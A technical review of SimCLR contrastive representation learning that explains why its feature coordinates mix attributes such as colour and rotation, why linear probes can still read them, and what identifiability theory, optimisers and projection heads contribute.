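The main test used Shapes3D, a set of 480,000 simple rendered scenes of an object in a room. Each scene is labelled with six attributes, three of which are colours. Wang and colleagues scored only the object's size, its type and the azimuth (the horizontal viewing angle), because SimCLR's augmentations alter the colours. The comparison models were variational autoencoders (VAEs), which learn to compress an image into a short code and reconstruct it, with a penalty that encourages independent coordinates. All the codes had only ten coordinates. A second test used handwritten digits in red or green and was scored on digit and colour.

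| Score | SimCLR, Shapes3D | VAE, Shapes3D | SimCLR, digits | VAE, digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitness | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.976 | 0.968 |
| Modularity | 0.678 | 0.820 | 0.767 | 0.664 |
| Interventional robustness | 0.439 | 0.284 | not measured | not measured |
| Linear classifier | 0.733 | 0.421 | 0.863 | 0.824 |
| Boosted trees | 0.536 | 0.352 | 0.876 | 0.948 |

On Shapes3D, SimCLR had higher explicitness and lower modularity than all five types of VAE in the study, so its attributes were easier to read but its coordinates mixed them more. A SimCLR coordinate carries roughly 57% as much information about each of the other two attributes as about its main one, compared with 42% for the plain VAE. These figures are root-mean-square averages calculated from the modularity formula, using SimCLR's score of 0.678.

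Wang and colleagues also changed one attribute at a time and plotted how much each coordinate varied. SimCLR's eighth coordinate responded to azimuth, type and size. The plot resembles the one Koyama and colleagues made for their digits, though it comes from a different dataset and a much smaller network.

Another hint is that boosted trees did worse than the linear classifier on SimCLR's Shapes3D code, with 54% accuracy against 73%, even though only the trees can fit nonlinear patterns. This would be expected if the information lies along oblique directions, which a weighted sum can follow directly but a tree must approximate with many small cuts. However, the gap was almost as large for IP-IRM, a modified SimCLR that Wang and colleagues built to separate attributes better and that had a higher modularity of 0.766. Both classifiers were trained on only 1,000 images, which may have hurt the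 trees more.

Other results in the table complicate the case for mixing. SimCLR did better than all five VAEs on the interventional score, which is also meant to measure modularity. By both measures, SimCLR's coordinates are far from cleanly separated, but the measures give different results on whether a VAE's are any better. On the digits, SimCLR was more modular than the plain VAE but less modular than three of the other VAEs.

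The digit scores also have a problem because most digits from 0 to 4 in that dataset are red and most from 5 to 9 are green. A coordinate that responded only to the digit's shape would therefore carry information about colour too, and would count as mixed under the modularity score. Koyama and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing hues and angles at random.

### Do augmentations get their own part of the code?

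Wang and colleagues argue that contrastive training splits the code into two parts, one that changes only when an augmentation is applied and one that changes only with the other differences between images. This appears to conflict with the mixed coordinates, because it implies that if colour and rotation are both among the augmentations, they would at least be separate from digit identity.

The argument starts from a part of the code that responds both to augmentations and to other differences between images. Its response to augmentations makes two views of the same image less alike, which raises the loss. Suppose instead that this part had the same value for all views of an image, with the values chosen to make different images as dissimilar as possible. Views of the same image would then be more alike and views of different images less alike, so the loss would fall. The best code should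 therefore contain a part that augmentations don't change.

Nothing in this argument separates one augmentation from another, and Wang and colleagues prove that the loss can't do so. Suppose that a coordinate $f_1$ responds only to rotation and $f_2$ only to colour. Replace them with

$$f_1' = \frac{f_1+f_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad f_2' = \frac{f_1-f_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Both new coordinates respond to rotation and to colour, but the dot product between any two images' codes is unchanged. The loss depends on the codes only through these dot products, so it is the same for the separated code and the mixed one. Apart from the scaling, the mixed code is the earlier toy code $(c+r,\ c-r)$.

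The same replacement works if $f_1$ responds to an augmentation and $f_2$ to the digit's identity. If a code that keeps these in two separate parts minimises the loss, so does a code that blends them. This undermines the original claim, at least as a claim about coordinates, because the split can hold for some choice of axes without holding for the coordinates the network outputs. The proof assumes a linear projection head, whereas the SimCLR encoder in the Shapes3D test had a nonlinear one.

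Their own evidence from photographs supports the same conclusion. They sorted SimCLR's coordinates by whether augmentations affect them, then trained a classifier on the affected ones alone. It recognised the objects nearly as well as a classifier with the full code. The affected coordinates therefore also carry a good deal of information about what the picture shows.

### Does SimCLR discard position, hue and rotation?

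Sharma's dissertation, *Towards Disentangled Representation Learning in Practice* (2024), concludes that with the augmentations people use in practice, "position, hue, and rotation information tend to be discarded", which seems to contradict the evidence for readable attributes. The dissertation bases this conclusion on experiments from a paper it reprints, *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021), so the two count as one piece of evidence.

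The experiments used Causal3DIdent, a set of rendered scenes in which a spotlight shines on one of seven objects, such as a teapot or a hare. The scenes vary in the object's position, rotation and hue, the spotlight's position and hue, and the background's hue. The encoder had an intermediate layer of 100 numbers, comparable to $h$, and an output of 8 numbers, comparable to $z$. The SimCLR loss acted on the output. Von Kügelgen and colleagues probed both layers with linear regression and with kernel ridge regression, a nonlinear method that can fit smooth curves.

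In this dataset, each class of object has preferred angles, and most classes have a preferred hue. By the rules that generated the images, a probe given only the object's class would get an R-squared of about 0.28 for each rotation angle and about 0.3 for the object's hue. Scores near those values are not evidence that the encoder recorded the attribute itself. The spotlight and background hues are independent of class, so their baseline is zero.

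The next table gives R-squared for two kinds of training. One used large crops and colour distortion, close to SimCLR's usual recipe. The other paired two renderings of the same scene with new object rotations and hues, and is the closest match to the digit experiment. Where R-squared differs across the three rotation angles, the table gives the range.

| Features and probe | Crops and colour distortion: rotation | Crops and colour distortion: background hue | New rotation and hues: rotation | New rotation and hues: background hue |
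|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, linear | 0.14–0.22 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Output, nonlinear | 0.72–0.78 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Intermediate layer, linear | 0.56–0.61 | 0.01 | 0.38–0.41 | 0.15 |
| Intermediate layer, nonlinear | 0.85–0.90 | 0.01 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.37 |

Whether SimCLR appears to discard rotation depends on the layer and the type of probe. In a single training set-up with crops and colour distortion, a linear probe on the output recovers less information about rotation than the class alone would give. A linear probe on the intermediate layer recovers about twice as much as the class would give, and a nonlinear probe there recovers nearly all the rotation information.

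Sharma's summary therefore doesn't fit the usual recipe very well for rotation and position. Even on the 8-number output, the nonlinear probe scored 0.74 for rotation and 0.59 for the object's position, averaged over the three axes. The summary does fit the encoder trained with crops alone, where the same scores were 0.02 and 0.09. But that encoder had learned little about the objects. A linear classifier on its output identified the class only 28% of the time, while background hue had an R-squared of 1.00. The encoder had evidently learned to match crops by background colour, the shortcut that SimCLR's colour distortion is meant to block.

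When partners differed in exactly the attributes under test, the readout of rotation worsened more. On the output, even a nonlinear probe predicted rotation no better than the class alone allows. On the intermediate layer, a linear probe scored about 0.4, which is modest but clearly above the class baseline. This score is the best available estimate of how well a linear probe reads rotation from SimCLR features after training that should remove it, because the corresponding 3DIEBench figures come from nonlinear probes and the angle errors from the digits are hard to interpret.

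The summary is accurate for hue. After training with the usual crops and colour distortion, no probe on either layer could read the background or spotlight hue, and the object's hue never scored above 0.29, which the class alone explains. When training used only crops, the linear probe read the background hue from the intermediate layer with an R-squared of 0.98, so the failure was not due to the probe itself.

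How well probes can read hue still varies with the crops and the images. When von Kügelgen and colleagues combined colour distortion with smaller crops, the linear score for background hue on the intermediate layer rose from 0.01 to 0.39. They also trained SimCLR on MPI3D-real, which contains photographs of objects on a robotic arm. With large crops and colour distortion, a nonlinear probe on a 5-number output scored 0.39 for background colour on these photographs, compared with 0.01 on the rendered scenes. The encoder also differed, so the images may not be the only cause.

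The ease of reading colour from the digits is harder to explain. Koyama and colleagues' colour jitter could turn any hue into any other, so weak augmentation is not the reason. The length of their code may matter, since it was much longer, at 512 numbers. In a simulation with artificial data, von Kügelgen and colleagues found that when a code is longer than necessary to hold the unchanging attributes, it also encodes attributes that the augmentations change. On the rendered scenes, however, varying the output between 4 and 12 numbers made little difference. The digit images are also far simpler than those scenes, with one saturated colour on a black background. None of these experiments varied length, images and augmentations one at a time, so the R-squared of about 0.91 for colour is best treated as specific to that encoder and those digits, not as a result about SimCLR in general.

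## Why does SimCLR's training leave the coordinates mixed?

SimCLR encoders differ greatly in how well a linear probe can read colour from their features, but the mixing of coordinates has a more general cause. Wang, Yue and colleagues showed that blending a colour coordinate with a rotation coordinate can leave SimCLR's loss unchanged. Any turn applied to all the codes together also leaves the loss unchanged, so if a code with separate coordinates minimises the loss, infinitely many mixed versions do too.

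### Turning all the codes together

Suppose an encoder describes each digit by two numbers, $a$ for its colour and $b$ for its tilt, so the code is $(a, b)$. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives every code new coordinates:

$$u = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{b-a}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Both coordinates now respond to both attributes, as in the toy code $(c+r,\ c-r)$.

The turn does not change the similarity between two digits. If their codes are (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. After the turn, the codes are about (4.95, 0.71) and (4.95, −0.71). The dot product is still 24 and the lengths are still 5, so the cosine similarity is still 0.96.

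For a code with any number of coordinates, a turn (or a mirror reflection) means multiplying every code by an orthogonal matrix $Q$, which is a matrix with $Q^\top Q = I$. For any two codes $z$ and $z'$,

$$(Qz)^\top (Qz') = z^\top Q^\top Q\, z' = z^\top z'$$

Setting $z' = z$ shows that lengths don't change either, so every cosine similarity stays the same. SimCLR's loss depends on the codes only through these similarities, so the turn doesn't change its value. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves this for every loss that depends only on dot products or Euclidean distances between pairs of codes. *CCAR* (2026) points out that supervised contrastive learning has the same symmetry, so using labels to choose the partners is not enough alone to separate the coordinates.

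SimCLR's network can produce the turned codes as easily as the originals. The last step of the projection head is multiplication by $W^{(2)}$, so replacing $W^{(2)}$ with $QW^{(2)}$ turns every projection and changes nothing else. For a projection of 128 numbers, specifying a turn takes 128 × 127/2 = 8,128 angles. A turn chosen at random almost certainly mixes colour and tilt, because they keep separate coordinates only under special turns, such as those that shuffle the colour coordinates among themselves.

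The loss does restrict the codes in other ways. *Dynamics Over Landscape* (2025) finds that, at minima of the contrastive loss, small changes to the codes raise the loss unless they are rigid rotations.

In the example, the turn raises Koyama and colleagues' overlap score from 0 to 1/2. In the original code, the normalised squared changes are (1, 0) for colour and (0, 1) for tilt, so the score is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. The turn splits each attribute's squared change equally between the two coordinates, so both lists become (1/2, 1/2) and the score is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2.

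Randomly turning a perfectly separated code of 512 coordinates gives an expected score of 1/514, almost the same as the earlier baseline for evenly spread changes. SimCLR's score on the digits was not far below that baseline, so a random turn of a separated code would account for most of the mixing seen there. But a code that never had a separated form could score the same.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained SimCLR on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs and fitted linear classifiers to the 2,048 output coordinates of its projection head. Accuracy was 66.8% with all the coordinates and 66.2% with a random quarter of them. The small drop is another sign that SimCLR spreads information widely. It could be spreading each attribute over many coordinates or storing the same information several times.

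### Why the probe does just as well

On the original code, a probe recovers $a$ with the weights (1, 0). On the turned code, it uses the weights $(1/\sqrt{2}, -1/\sqrt{2})$, because

$$\frac{u - v}{\sqrt{2}} = a$$

The same holds for any probe and any turn. If a probe has weights $w$ on $z$, then the weights $Qw$ on $Qz$ give the same output for every image:

$$(Qw)^\top (Qz) = w^\top z$$

The best achievable R-squared is therefore the same for both codes.

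The ridge penalty, a common protection against overfitting, adds $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights to the probe's error. Turning the weights doesn't change this sum, which is 1 in both versions of the example, so a ridge probe makes the same predictions whichever code it is trained on. A lasso penalty would change with the turn, because it uses the sum of the weights' absolute values, which rises from 1 to 1.41.

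An ordinary least-squares probe also works when the codes are stretched or skewed. If we multiply every code $z$ by an invertible matrix $M$, the weights $(M^{-1})^\top w$ give the same output on $Mz$ as $w$ gave on $z$. But these weights can be much larger than $w$, so a ridge penalty may now affect the fit.

For example, suppose colour $a$ has a variance of 1, is unrelated to tilt $b$, and is stored by the encoder at a tenth of its original scale, as $(a/10,\ b)$. An unpenalised probe uses a weight of 10 and recovers $a$ perfectly. With a ridge penalty of $\lambda$ = 0.01 added to the mean squared error, the best weight is only 5, so the probe predicts half of $a$ and its R-squared is 0.75. If colour were stored at its original scale, the same penalty would leave R-squared at 0.9999. This could matter for SimCLR because its training pulls together partners with different colours, which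 may shrink the scale of colour in the code without removing it.

### Why an L1 loss can pick out axes

L1 length, the sum of the absolute changes in the coordinates, depends on the axes. A change of 1 in colour alone is (1, 0) in the original code, with an L1 length of 1. In the turned code, the same change is about (0.71, −0.71), with an L1 length of about 1.41. Its Euclidean length is 1 in both. If the change were spread evenly over 512 coordinates, its L1 length would be about 22.6.

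In the basic loss that Koyama and colleagues proposed, rotating the codes leaves the entropy term unchanged, so only the L1 term can differ between the original and rotated codes. When each pair differs only in colour or only in tilt, the L1 term favours putting colour and tilt in separate coordinates.

When both attributes change together, the turned code can have the smaller L1 length. If colour and tilt each change by 1, the length is 2 in the original code but 1.41 in the turned code, where the whole change falls on $u$. Koyama and colleagues' informal argument for their loss assumes that each family of augmentations includes leaving the image unchanged, which allows one attribute to change at a time. If the two changes are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, the average L1 length is the same at every angle. If they instead follow a Laplace distribution, in which most changes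 are small and a few are large, the average is smallest when the coordinates are separate.

Forbidding negative numbers also breaks the symmetry. If one image has the code (1, 0) and another has (0, 1), turning the axes by 45 degrees gives the first image a negative coordinate, so the turned code is not allowed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues added a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to the output used in the contrastive loss. About 90% of the coordinates were then zero for any given image, while ordinary SimCLR codes had almost no zeros.

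They also measured how much information each coordinate carries that the others lack. The best coordinate scored 7.43, compared with 0.88 for SimCLR, although the averages over all coordinates were nearly equal. The accuracy of a linear probe on the encoder's output hardly changed, at 69.4% against 68.7%. Rearranging the information among coordinates had little effect on how much of it a probe could read.

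### When does training recover the attributes themselves?

The symmetry argument explains why the coordinates can be mixed, but it doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can read anything, because it applies equally to features that have lost all information about colour. Identifiability theory addresses this gap. It concerns when training must recover the factors that generated the images, and up to what kind of transformation.

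The best-known result for contrastive learning comes from Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*. They prove that the code equals the true factors up to an orthogonal matrix and a change of scale, if the following assumptions hold:

- The factors are points spread evenly over a sphere, and different factors always give different images.
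- A partner's factors follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a bell-shaped distribution on the sphere that makes nearby points more likely but gives every point some probability.
- The encoder is smooth, flexible enough to match this distribution, and reaches the lowest possible loss with unlimited negatives.

The proof has three steps. First, with unlimited negatives, the loss measures the mismatch between the true distribution of partners and the one implied by the encoder's similarities. Second, the two distributions match at the minimum, so the dot product between any two codes is a fixed multiple of the dot product between their factors. Third, a map from a sphere to a sphere that preserves dot products up to a fixed multiple can only rotate or reflect the sphere, apart from scaling it. Under these assumptions, a linear probe recovers every factor perfectly, but the loss does not prevent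 the coordinates from mixing them.

Zimmermann and colleagues also prove a version for losses based on other distances. This version assumes that the factors fill a convex region, such as a box, and that the loss uses the same distance that determines how likely partners are. If that distance is L1, training recovers each factor in its own coordinate, up to order, sign and scale. Euclidean distance is the exception among Lp distances. Rotating the axes doesn't change it, so the factors can stay mixed.

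One experiment used ten artificial factors that a random neural network had scrambled. Its coordinate match score pairs each coordinate of the code with a different factor and averages the correlations, so a perfect match scores 1. For partners drawn from a Laplace distribution, a loss based on squared Euclidean distance gave a linear-probe R-squared of 0.996 but a coordinate match of only 0.60. A loss based on L1 distance raised the match to 0.99.

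They then trained on 3DIdent, a set of 250,000 rendered pictures of a coloured object, with ten known factors that include its rotation and hue:

| Partners | Loss and output | Linear probe (R-squared) | Coordinate match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar factor values | Squared distance, output confined to a box | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Similar factor values | Squared distance, unrestricted output | 0.96 | 0.55 |
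| Similar factor values | Cosine similarity | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| SimCLR's image augmentations | Cosine similarity | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The probe does equally well in the first two rows, but the coordinate match differs greatly. The loss has no preferred axes in either case, but the box does. A square turned by 45 degrees no longer fits inside its original outline, and the same is true of a ten-dimensional box.

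The last two rows are closer to ordinary SimCLR and further from the theorem's assumptions. The factors in this dataset fill a box, which an encoder can't map onto a sphere without distortion. Zimmermann and colleagues attribute the further drop in the last row to image augmentations, which produce partners that match the loss's assumptions less closely than in the row above. The theory therefore predicts linear readability best in settings that differ from normal SimCLR training.

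The rotated digits depart from the assumptions in another way. Partners there always show the same digit, so some factors never differ within a pair. Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026), in *The Loss Is Not Enough*, prove that an orthogonal copy of the factors then no longer minimises the loss. Let $s$ stand for the factors that partners share and $c$ for those that differ. A code that shrinks $c$ slightly and then rescales to length one,

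$$\frac{(s,\ \lambda c)}{\|(s,\ \lambda c)\|} \quad \text{with } \lambda \text{ just below } 1,$$

achieves a lower loss. It makes partners more alike, and to a first approximation it doesn't reduce how evenly the codes cover the sphere.

Their experiments with artificial data show that the distortion can be much greater. They took points on a sphere in three dimensions and turned them into observations in five different ways. When partners could differ in every factor, a linear probe on a plain neural network's code had an R-squared of at least 0.99 in all five cases. When partners always shared the first factor, R-squared fell to between 0.05 and 0.25 in four cases and to 0.72 in the fifth. Encoders designed to reverse the process that made the observations raised R-squared to at least 0.88.

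A convolutional network's structure suits images better than a plain network's does, although it isn't designed to reverse the rendering of digits. The architecture, as well as the loss, may therefore help make colour readable in the digit experiment. The symmetry argument still applies here, because it doesn't depend on assumptions about the data.

*InfoNCE* (2024) studies factors that vary by different amounts between partners, using a contrastive loss that learns a separate weight for each coordinate. This loss recovers the factors, except that a turn can still mix those with equal weights. It could separate colour from tilt if they varied by different amounts, but SimCLR gives every coordinate the same weight.

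Linear recovery also extends beyond contrastive losses. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) proves recovery up to an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) for any self-supervised method that matches its codes to a suitable predictive model. Mikulasch and Zenke (2026), in *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals Under Nuisance*, extend this to images that also contain unpredictable variation private to each view. If the predictable factors and the learned model are both Gaussian with fixed variance, and training keeps all the predictable information, a linear readout recovers those factors exactly. Separating them into one factor per coordinate requires further conditions, such as variances that change with the context.

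Even when the theory applies, the training method affects the result. Mikulasch and Zenke compared four ways of estimating how spread out the codes are. The method they relate to SimCLR gave an R-squared of 0.83 with five factors and 0.44 with twenty. Two of the others stayed at 0.98 or above throughout.

### Do ReLUs and Adam favour particular axes?

The symmetry is exact for the projection $z$, but most probes take the representation $h$ as input. The head begins by multiplying $h$ by a learned matrix. If we multiply every $h$ by an invertible matrix, we can adjust the head's matrix to cancel the change, and the loss stays the same. The loss therefore doesn't favour any axes in $h$, but the encoder's architecture or the training procedure might.

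A ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so its result depends on the axes. Applied to (1, −1), it gives (1, 0). If the axes are first turned by 45 degrees, the same point becomes (0, −1.41) and the ReLU gives (0, 0), which is still (0, 0) after the axes are turned back. Normalisation layers that rescale each channel separately also depend on the axes. The average pooling at the end of a ResNet does not, because averaging over positions gives the same result whether the channels are turned before or after.

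In a standard ResNet, $h$ is an average of ReLU outputs, so none of its coordinates can be negative, but they can still be mixed. If $a$ and $b$ lie between −1 and 1, adding 1.5 to both turned coordinates makes them positive, and the probe's constant term can cancel the addition. Forbidding negative numbers worked for Wang, Zhang and colleagues because the loss acted directly on the non-negative numbers and pushed the dot products of unrelated images towards zero.

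*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) provides direct evidence that activation functions such as ReLU can influence which axes features align with. In small networks, features clustered around the axes along which the activation function operated. Changing those axes moved the clusters to the new ones. The pattern became consistent only after training.

Studies of larger image networks disagree about how far training leads to the same axes:

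- *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compares convolutional networks trained from different random starting weights. Their coordinates matched better in the original axes than after a turn, and the match declined gradually as the turn increased.
- *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) reports that the coordinates of two trained networks matched less well than those of two untrained ones, except in the narrowest networks.

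These findings are compatible because the comparisons use different baselines. Trained networks can match better in their own axes than in turned ones and still match less well than untrained networks do. The second study also randomly turned the axes of an early layer in a trained network and retrained the later layers. Accuracy fell about as much as if the early layers had never been trained, so the later layers evidently needed particular axes.

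In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (2025), Srivastava, Williams and colleagues tested whether favoured axes improve performance. They trained 180 image classifiers, pushing some towards the axes of a reference network and others away from them. Those pushed towards the reference classified images more accurately, especially when the push acted on deeper layers. However, the study's measure of alignment also reflects the overall content of a layer, so pushing a network away may have removed useful information as well as changing its axes.

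Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues found consistent axes across image networks with different architectures and training objectives (*Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, 2025). *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proposes one explanation, that hard tasks constrain a network so much that particular axes emerge.

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, aligned the features of two separately trained ResNet-18 networks. The remaining error was 0.382 when the alignment could only reorder coordinates and change their signs, and 0.206 when it could also rotate the axes. Allowing rotation can never make the best fit worse, so a lower error alone doesn't show that the axes are arbitrary. The size of the drop does suggest that the two networks' axes differed by more than order and sign.

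The optimiser, the rule that updates the weights, can also favour axes. Plain gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, so turning the axes doesn't affect its path. Adam, another optimiser, rescales the step for each weight by that weight's recent gradients, so its first step moves all weights by about the same amount. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 1), gradient descent moves them in the ratio 3 to 1, but Adam's first step moves them equally. If we first turn the axes by 45 degrees, Adam takes equal-sized steps along the new axes, which together move only the first of the original weights.

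The clearest evidence of this effect comes from transformers, the networks behind language models. Learned matrices in each layer read from and write to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found extreme values in 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer, although the symmetry argument suggests that no coordinate should be special. They ruled out the normalisation layers as the cause, found strong evidence against rounding errors, and suspected Adam.

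Caples and Neuhaus tested this suspicion in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* by training the same small language model with Adam and with gradient descent. They measured excess kurtosis, which is near 0 if the coordinates' values follow a bell curve and high if a few values are much larger than the rest. It rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent.

Koyama and colleagues trained with Adam, so the same effect could have occurred in their encoder. The original SimCLR used LARS, an optimiser that rescales whole layers instead of individual weights, and so doesn't have this bias.

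Even when a network has special coordinates, they may differ between training runs. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports that separately trained transformers differ by an essentially random rotation of their axes, which a single orthogonal matrix can undo. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) finds a modest preference for individual coordinates that is almost absent before training, and notes that image networks show a much stronger preference.

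Even if training favours particular axes, those axes may not separate colour from rotation. *Partially canonical axes* points out that a coordinate can carry more information than a random direction without representing a single attribute. The digits' overlap score hints at a faint separation in SimCLR's features. Scoring the frozen features in their original axes and after many random rotations of those axes would show whether that separation is real, without training another encoder.

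## Why do colour and rotation survive training that should remove them?

The symmetry of the loss explains why SimCLR's coordinates can mix colour and rotation, but a probe can only read them if the encoder has kept them. According to a theorem by von Kügelgen and colleagues, contrastive training under idealised conditions keeps exactly what the augmentations leave unchanged, so an encoder that learns to match recoloured, rotated digits should lose both colour and angle. Real training departs from these conditions in several ways, and only some of them apply to the digits.

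### What the theorem predicts

Von Kügelgen and colleagues describe each image by hidden numbers in two groups. The content $c$ is the same in an image and its altered copy, while the style $s$ can differ. For the coloured digits, shape is content, and hue and angle are style. An encoder $g$, whose outputs all lie between 0 and 1, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\|g(x)-g(\tilde{x})\|^2\,\big] - H(g(x))$$

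where $x$ is an image, $\tilde{x}$ is its altered copy and $H$ is entropy. This is Koyama and colleagues' basic loss with squared Euclidean distance in place of L1 distance. SimCLR's loss roughly approximates it when there are very many negatives.

By the theorem, every encoder that reaches the minimum satisfies $g(x) = h(c)$ for some invertible function $h$. Its output determines the content completely and does not depend on the style at all. The proof runs as follows:

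1. The first term is zero if an image and its copy always get the same code, and the entropy is highest if the codes fill the available space evenly. An encoder can achieve both by computing the content and stretching it to fill the space, so every minimiser must achieve both.
2. If the code depended on style anywhere, some changes of style would change the code. Such changes occur with positive probability, so the first term would be above zero.
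3. The code therefore depends only on content, and a smooth function of the content that fills the space evenly has to be invertible.

The theorem requires a smooth, invertible process that turns the hidden numbers into images, and augmentations that change every style number at least sometimes. It also requires unlimited data, an encoder that reaches the minimum, and an output with exactly as many numbers as the content has. The function $h$ can be very complicated, so the theorem does not guarantee that a linear probe can read even the content.

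In a simulation with five content and five style numbers, a nonlinear regression on the trained encoder's output predicted content with an R-squared of 1.00 and style with an R-squared of 0.07. When the style partly depended on the content, the R-squared for style rose to 0.80. This is consistent with the theorem, because a probe can infer such a style from the content alone. A probe can't infer a digit's angle or hue from its shape, because the angles and hues were random and unrelated to the shapes.

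### Attributes that augmentation changes only partly

An attribute that the augmentations never change counts as content. SimCLR's default recipe does not rotate images, so orientation is content, and it is unsurprising that a probe can read it from ordinary SimCLR features. But training can also lose content. When von Kügelgen and colleagues trained an encoder to match renderings that differed only in hue, a nonlinear probe on its output recovered the object's position along one axis with an R-squared of only 0.15. They suggest that with a limited number of negatives, the encoder can tell the images apart without recording everything that matched renderings share.

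SimCLR's default colour distortion also preserves some of the hue. Chen and colleagues' code applies the distortion to 80% of views and shifts the hue by at most a fifth of the colour circle (72 degrees) in either direction. If we write hue as a sine and a cosine and ignore the views that turn grey, the hues of two views of the same image have a correlation of about 0.65. When one view shows a red car, the other will often show it as reddish or orange, so a rough record of hue helps to identify the other view of the same image.

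The theorem's encoder has only enough outputs for the content, so it has no room for such a record. A real SimCLR encoder usually has more outputs, but that doesn't guarantee that hue survives. After training with the same colour distortion and large crops, no probe could read the background hue of the rendered scenes.

Even the renderings with new rotations and hues overlapped with their partners in this way. Von Kügelgen and colleagues drew each new value from a bell curve centred on the old one, so the old and new values have a correlation of roughly 0.3 if the old values are evenly spread. This correlation may partly explain the R-squared of about 0.4 for the linear readout of rotation from their intermediate layer.

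The digit experiment has no such overlap, because its augmentations could produce any hue and any angle. If both were drawn uniformly, an image's hue and angle carry no information about its partner's, so recording them cannot help the encoder match the two.

### What the projection head removes

SimCLR's loss acts on the projection $z$, so the theorem applies most directly to $z$, and the representation $h$ may keep more information. To test this, Chen and colleagues added rotation, noise or Sobel filtering (which leaves mainly the edges in an image) to the usual augmentations, then trained probes to identify the alteration from $h$ or from $z$. The probes were small nonlinear networks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), so the results do not show what a linear probe could read.

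| What the MLP predicts | Guessing | From $h$ | From $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| Rotation by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees | 25% | 67.6% | 25.6% |
| Original or with added noise | 50% | 99.5% | 59.6% |
| Original or Sobel-filtered | 50% | 96.6% | 56.3% |

Training included rotation as an augmentation, yet $h$ kept a good deal of information about it, while $z$ kept almost none. Both vectors had 2,048 numbers, so the difference isn't due to length. Even $z$ shows whether an image is in colour or greyscale, but that is an easier question than which colour it is, and guessing "colour" every time would be right for four fifths of the images. Linear probes on a much larger SimCLR model, described earlier, also identified alterations better from $h$ than from $z$.

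For example, suppose $h$ has one coordinate for shape and one for colour, and two views of a digit have the codes (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0. A linear head that multiplies the second coordinate by 0.01 turns them into (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01), which have a similarity of 0.9998. The colours still differ as much as before in $h$, but that difference now hardly affects the loss, so training puts little pressure on the encoder to remove it.

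Some evidence suggests that trained heads work like this. When Chen and colleagues used a linear head with 2,048 inputs and outputs, its matrix had only a few large eigenvalues. They infer that the matrix is approximately low-rank, which would mean most directions in $h$ barely affect $z$. Singular values, which measure how far a matrix stretches or shrinks each direction, would be a more reliable guide than eigenvalues.

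A linear head applies the same matrix to every image, which limits what it can remove. As a digit's hue moves around the colour circle, its code $h$ traces a closed loop, and the loops for different digits may run in different directions. *The Geometry of Projection Heads* (Chaudhry, 2026) analyses how a nonlinear head can adjust its mapping to each part of the space and shrink each loop towards a single point. Chaudhry argues that the head then provides the invariance the loss requires, so the encoder doesn't have to. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that a nonlinear head improved ImageNet accuracy by about 3 points over a linear head and by more than 10 over no head.

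Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck*, put a limit on the benefit. For an attribute $Y$, a rearranged version of their upper bound is

$$I(Y;h) - I(Y;z) \le H(h \mid z)$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $H(h \mid z)$ is the uncertainty about $h$ that remains once $z$ is known. So $h$ can hold more information about colour than $z$ does only if the head discards something. The bound does not imply that the discarded information is about colour. In SimCLR models with different heads, estimates of this bound and a related lower bound tracked how well a classifier on $h$ could identify objects, but Ouyang and colleagues did not test nuisance attributes.

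If the head ignores colour, $h$ can contain colour but doesn't have to. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) gives a similar example with image classifiers. Adding to a network's representation features that respond to flips, colour jitter, crops and rotations let probes identify these transformations much more accurately, while the classifier's outputs stayed exactly the same. Likewise, two SimCLR encoders could have the same loss but differ greatly in how well a probe can read colour from $h$.

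Projection heads also change information other than nuisance attributes. In *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics*, Aubret, Triesch and Teulière (2026) estimate that standard crops of an ImageNet photograph show different kinds of object about 15% of the time. They found that layers inside the head usually reflect which objects appear together, such as forks and food, better than the encoder does. Co-occurrence cannot affect the digits, because each image has one object and is not cropped.

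Von Kügelgen and colleagues argue that the layer before the head is useful because it keeps content that the output has lost, not because it preserves style. The object position that scored 0.15 at the output, for example, scored 0.88 at the intermediate layer. But their own measurements show that style survives there too, so the head evidently removed both. When partners differed in position, making it style, the R-squared for position along the same axis was 0.01 at the output and 0.75 at the intermediate layer. A linear probe on the intermediate layer still scored 0.43.

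### How a probe magnifies a small signal

Colour can also survive in the vector on which the loss is computed, because the loss is almost the same whether that vector is exactly or only nearly invariant to colour. Suppose the vector has length 1 and mostly encodes shape, with two coordinates, 0.05 cos θ and 0.05 sin θ, that encode the hue θ. Hue then accounts for 0.25% of the vector's squared length. If two views have the same shape and unrelated hues, their average similarity is 0.9975 instead of 1.

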